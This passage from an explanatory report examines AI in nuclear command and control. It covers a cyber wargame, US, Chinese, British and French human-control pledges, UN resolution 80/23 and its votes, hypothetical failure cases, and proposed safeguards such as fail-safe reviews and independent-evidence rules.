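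Some teams responded to the weakness by giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or by automating retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. Under that order, a cyberattack meant to prevent a nuclear launch could have caused one. Several teams saw automation as a way to deter attacks, as Schelling's logic would suggest.

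The game is only indirect evidence about tracking software, because it involved cyberattacks rather than AI. Nobody played the neighbour, so teams never had to deal with a response. Schneider and colleagues simulated the worst case, so the cyber weapon was probably much more powerful than a real one would be. Only 9% of teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, which is about ten teams at most, so the difference between 21% and 11% could easily be due to chance. That 9% is far below the rate in Payne's games between language models, but the rules were too different for a direct comparison.

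Schneider and colleagues recommend command networks with more connections and fewer central points, so an attacker cannot be confident of disabling them all at once. This would raise *F* for the attacker while leaving the launch decision to people.

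## What have governments promised about human control, and what would it prevent?

The United States, China, Britain and France have publicly endorsed human control, the principle that people, not machines, decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. None of them has put this principle in a treaty. Some of their statements cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information used to make it.

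### The wording and its legal force

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise, in a 2022 joint paper for the United Nations on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states. They said they would "maintain human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" could extend the promise beyond the order to use the weapons to early warning and intelligence. But the three governments did not say which actions are critical or how much involvement is enough. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, notes in an article for the Arms Control Association that the paper does not mention AI.

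According to Shanahan, the State Department put almost the same wording in a draft of its declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. Their statement covers the decision but not the warnings, intelligence or advice that lead to it. It has no legal force, and Shanahan wrote in 2025 that it remained to be seen whether later administrations would follow through.

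The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, also makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This means a launch must not go ahead unless people act to carry it out. The section is only a statement of policy, with no penalty, required test or duty to report. It also welcomes the careful use of AI to make communications and early-warning networks more secure.

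Congress was considering a stricter rule in 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (*Arms Control Today*, July/August), reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next defence act on 10 June. The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Liang wrote that the Senate provisions, then still a committee proposal, faced an uncertain path through Congress.

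The Senate draft largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. In their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), the ban binds the secretary of defense "except as may be provided in another statute". This clause would let a later Congress authorise an exception without repealing the ban. The bill also makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of AI as far as practicable. The committee left out a proposal by another Democratic senator, Kirsten Gillibrand, to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

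### What the UN asked for, and who refused

Mexico brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025. It told the Assembly's disarmament committee that its draft would create no new process and cost nothing, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution has four main parts:

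- It demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".
- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which began in autumn 2026.

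The word "demands" is stronger than the resolution's legal force, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

The resolution cites the statements by the United States, China, Britain and France, but none by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Officials from those five countries may have made less formal statements. When President Putin praised Petrov in October 2026, for example, he favoured human judgement but did not commit Russia to a rule.

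The request to publish policies may not apply to every nuclear-armed state either, because "nuclear-weapon states" in UN usage usually means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. AI was a subject in the treaty's 2026 review cycle, which Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) assesses, but India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

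The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* gives the earlier committee vote, which was 115 to 8. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarised the reasons six of these states gave.

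| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems |
| Russia | Against | It was too early for the Assembly to discuss the subject, because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed it among themselves |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states' reasons |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond command systems, and differences in how states run and disclose those systems |
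| India | Abstained | None in the RSIS summary |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None in the RSIS summary |

The complaint about AI's benefits has some basis, because the resolution mentions opportunities to use AI for verifying disarmament but not for detecting false alarms or protecting communications. Some states without nuclear weapons had similar doubts. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because the text needed to balance risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

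But the resolution would not stop a state from using AI to improve its warning system, since it calls only for people to keep control of systems that use AI. The United States, Britain and France had already promised something close to this in 2022. Their votes against it therefore suggest that they did not want the Assembly to set expectations for their command systems, more than that they had abandoned human control. RSIS interprets the opposition in much the same way.

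The United States objected more harshly to a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying that the UN was heading towards "centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It had supported a similar resolution in 2024, so its position on international rules for military AI hardened between the two votes.

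States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure it, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, identifies three limits on what resolution 80/23 can achieve: the divide between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states, rivalry, and uneven commitments.

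### Three hypothetical cases

**A machine launches by itself.** Every one of these commitments rules out connecting a state's warning software directly to its missiles so that the software fires them when it detects an attack. Leaders have little desire to give up the decision to launch, so the commitments mostly forbid something they did not plan to do. They could still matter to a government tempted to use an automated threat to coerce an opponent.

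Decisions made in advance are harder to classify. In the automatic mode of the proposed American "dead hand", software would authorise a response that the president had already chosen. A government could argue that a person had made the decision, as Biden and Xi agreed a person should. That argument is weaker under Section 1638, which refers to human actions in carrying out the president's decision. The Soviet Perimeter system would probably have met both standards, because officers in a bunker had to decide whether to launch.

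**A leader approves a launch on a false AI assessment.** Suppose software misreads satellite data and reports a mass attack with 97% confidence. Warning officers pass on the figure, the president orders retaliation, and crews authenticate the order and fire. The government has kept its promise of human control, because people acted at every step. Even the 2022 wording permits this, because officers helped inform the president by passing on the figure.

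The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they must rely on them. The experiments on automation bias give this argument some support, since many participants followed wrong advice they were free to reject. A promise of human control would also not prevent a leader from launching because of a mistaken human analyst or a faulty fixed-rule computer.

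One could read the Senate draft more strictly, because software that advises a president is arguably used "for" the decision. This reading is unlikely to prevail, because the bill's general policy is to maximise the use of AI and the committee chose to leave out the ban on targeting. Gillibrand's proposal would have affected this case more directly, since targeting work shapes the options a president sees.

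**An early intelligence summary is wrong.** Suppose that, three weeks before a crisis, a language model summarises intercepted messages for an intelligence office. The messages describe an exercise, but the summary omits this and refers to preparations for a strike. An analyst repeats the claim in a report, which a second office uses in its own assessment. When the president hears that the adversary has been preparing to attack, nobody in the room knows that the claim came from a language model's summary.

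The mistake would make any later false alarm more believable, because leaders would already think an attack was likely. Most of the commitments do not cover this case, because the language model did not make the launch decision and was not part of the nuclear command system.

| Commitment | Legal force | Machine launches by itself | Leader approves a launch on a false AI assessment | Faulty summary far upstream |
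|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Political promise | Forbidden | Permitted if people took part in preparing the assessment | Unclear, because "critical" has no definition |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Political promise | Forbidden | Permitted | Not covered |
| Section 1638 | Law, but only a statement of policy | Against US policy | Permitted | Not covered |
| Resolution 80/23 | Not binding | Against the Assembly's demand | Permitted if people oversaw the system | Not covered outside nuclear command systems |
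| Senate draft, 2026 | Binding if enacted | Forbidden unless another law allows it | Permitted on the likelier reading | Not covered by the nuclear ban |

### Shanahan's argument about AI outside the launch decision

Shanahan thinks the faulty summary is the kind of case governments neglect. He welcomes the agreement that people should make launch decisions, but says it distracts from everything that shapes those decisions. American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. A promise that people will make the decision doesn't prevent AI from influencing the planning and monitoring that come before it.

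AI errors could also come from outside the formal nuclear system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many more conventional sensors, intelligence tools and networks pass information to them. Shanahan's examples include image-recognition models from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and language models that staff use to analyse a mission. An error in one of these could spread to others, and leaders might not know that AI had affected what they were reading. He expects AI agents, which can take actions across several systems without waiting for instructions, to make such errors harder to predict.

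He sees clear value in using AI for warhead safety, and possible benefits for early warning. But he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to map how AI in conventional systems could influence a nuclear decision.

The argument identifies a plausible way for AI errors to reach nuclear decisions but does not show how often this would happen. Shanahan describes no case in which it has. Intelligence officers also passed on misleading reports long before AI, as Soviet officers abroad reportedly did under Project RYaN. Language models could make the problem worse if many offices used the same one, because the same mistake would appear in several reports, which would then seem to confirm each other.

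In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. The military's use of AI has grown since then. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, where it helps analyse large streams of data. Daryl Kimball quoted the remark that July in the Arms Control Association speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A promise limited to launch decisions therefore leaves out work the command considers central, although the remark is not evidence that AI takes part in those decisions.

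### Turning the promise into safeguards

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The main obstacle to such agreements is verification. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see whether software or a person assessed a warning. A state would be reluctant to let foreigners examine its command system, and it could change the software after they left. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons.

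Safeguards that a state adopts for its own protection avoid part of this difficulty, because they are useful even if nobody else can check them. They still face the objection that limits on AI could keep out systems safer than the ones in use.

#### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These independent, periodic reviews look for ways that nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Some assumptions behind earlier reviews may not hold for AI, such as that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately.

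A broad review is the safeguard most likely to catch the faulty summary, because reviewers could trace information from the president's briefing back to the software that helped produce it. They would need access to intelligence offices as well as nuclear commands, and they would have to repeat the review often, because companies update their models much faster than armed forces replace radars.

Other countries could confirm that a review had taken place but not that it was honest or thorough. A government would have good reason to keep the findings secret, because they would list weaknesses in its systems. Reviewers might also recommend removing a program that prevented more false alarms than it caused, because its risks were unfamiliar. To avoid this, they would have to examine the older equipment just as critically.

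#### A risk assessment framework

A risk assessment framework sets tests for each new tool before the military relies on it, whereas a review looks at the whole system. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon, Strategic Command and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads write such a framework together. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it.

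Testers would measure how often a model invents false information, using data similar to what it would process in service. They would also watch how operators use it under realistic conditions and simulate attacks on its data and code. The standards would be stricter for early warning and decision support than for modelling how warheads age. The tests could catch some of the errors that lead to a false assessment, but they would not cover a language model in an intelligence office unless officials classed its work as nuclear.

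The federation does not propose a maximum error rate, and setting one would be difficult because nobody can test a system against real nuclear attacks. The test results would also be classified, so foreign governments would have to take them on trust. Testing also requires money and staff. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking military AI, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would also create a database of AI failures and near misses, which could eventually give testers better evidence than simulations do.

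A fixed standard could also block an imperfect tool that made fewer mistakes than the crew or computer it would replace. Testers could reduce this risk by running the old and new systems on the same data. They would also have to test the operators, because a more accurate program can still lead to worse decisions if operators stop checking it.

#### Required independent evidence

A government could forbid its officers to treat an AI warning as confirmed until they had supporting evidence that had not passed through the same software. American crews already compare satellite data with radar data, so this would extend an existing rule to cover shared software and training data. Of the four safeguards, this one addresses the false assessment most directly. Shanahan's disclosure rule would support it, because officers cannot tell whether two reports are independent unless they know whether the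 same model helped write both.

A country's own inspectors could test the rule by feeding a simulated attack into one channel during an exercise and seeing whether the crew stopped. They would have to isolate the exercise from the live system, as NORAD learned in 1979. Foreign governments could not observe the test without learning how the warning system worked.

Supporters of AI can object that a program combining all the data may recognise a real attack or a false alarm that separate sensors would miss. The rule could allow such a program if crews can also see the original data. A harder problem is that an enemy could destroy the second source. A state that refused to act without it might lose the chance to launch before impact, so the rule suits states that do not need to launch that early.

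#### Crisis communication links

A direct link between governments lets one side ask about an ambiguous event before acting on it. It could help after all internal checks had failed, whether the error came from a sensor, a person or AI. In 1995, a Russian officer with a way to reach Norwegian officials within minutes might have learned that the rocket was carrying scientific instruments.

But leaders cannot simply trust the answer, because a government that had launched an attack would deny it too. If attackers and innocent governments were equally likely to issue a denial, the denial would not change the odds that an attack was under way. An explanation the other side can check, such as a launch site and a flight path to compare with the radar track, is more useful. The link would also need a reliable way to confirm who was speaking. Shanahan warns that adversaries could use AI to fake audio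 or video of a leader during a crisis.

The objection about losing safer systems hardly applies to a communication link, which does not restrict what software a state can use. Its main limitation is time. A call that took five minutes to connect and answer would use up most of the seven minutes that Blair estimates a president would have, unless the government had already decided that it could wait.
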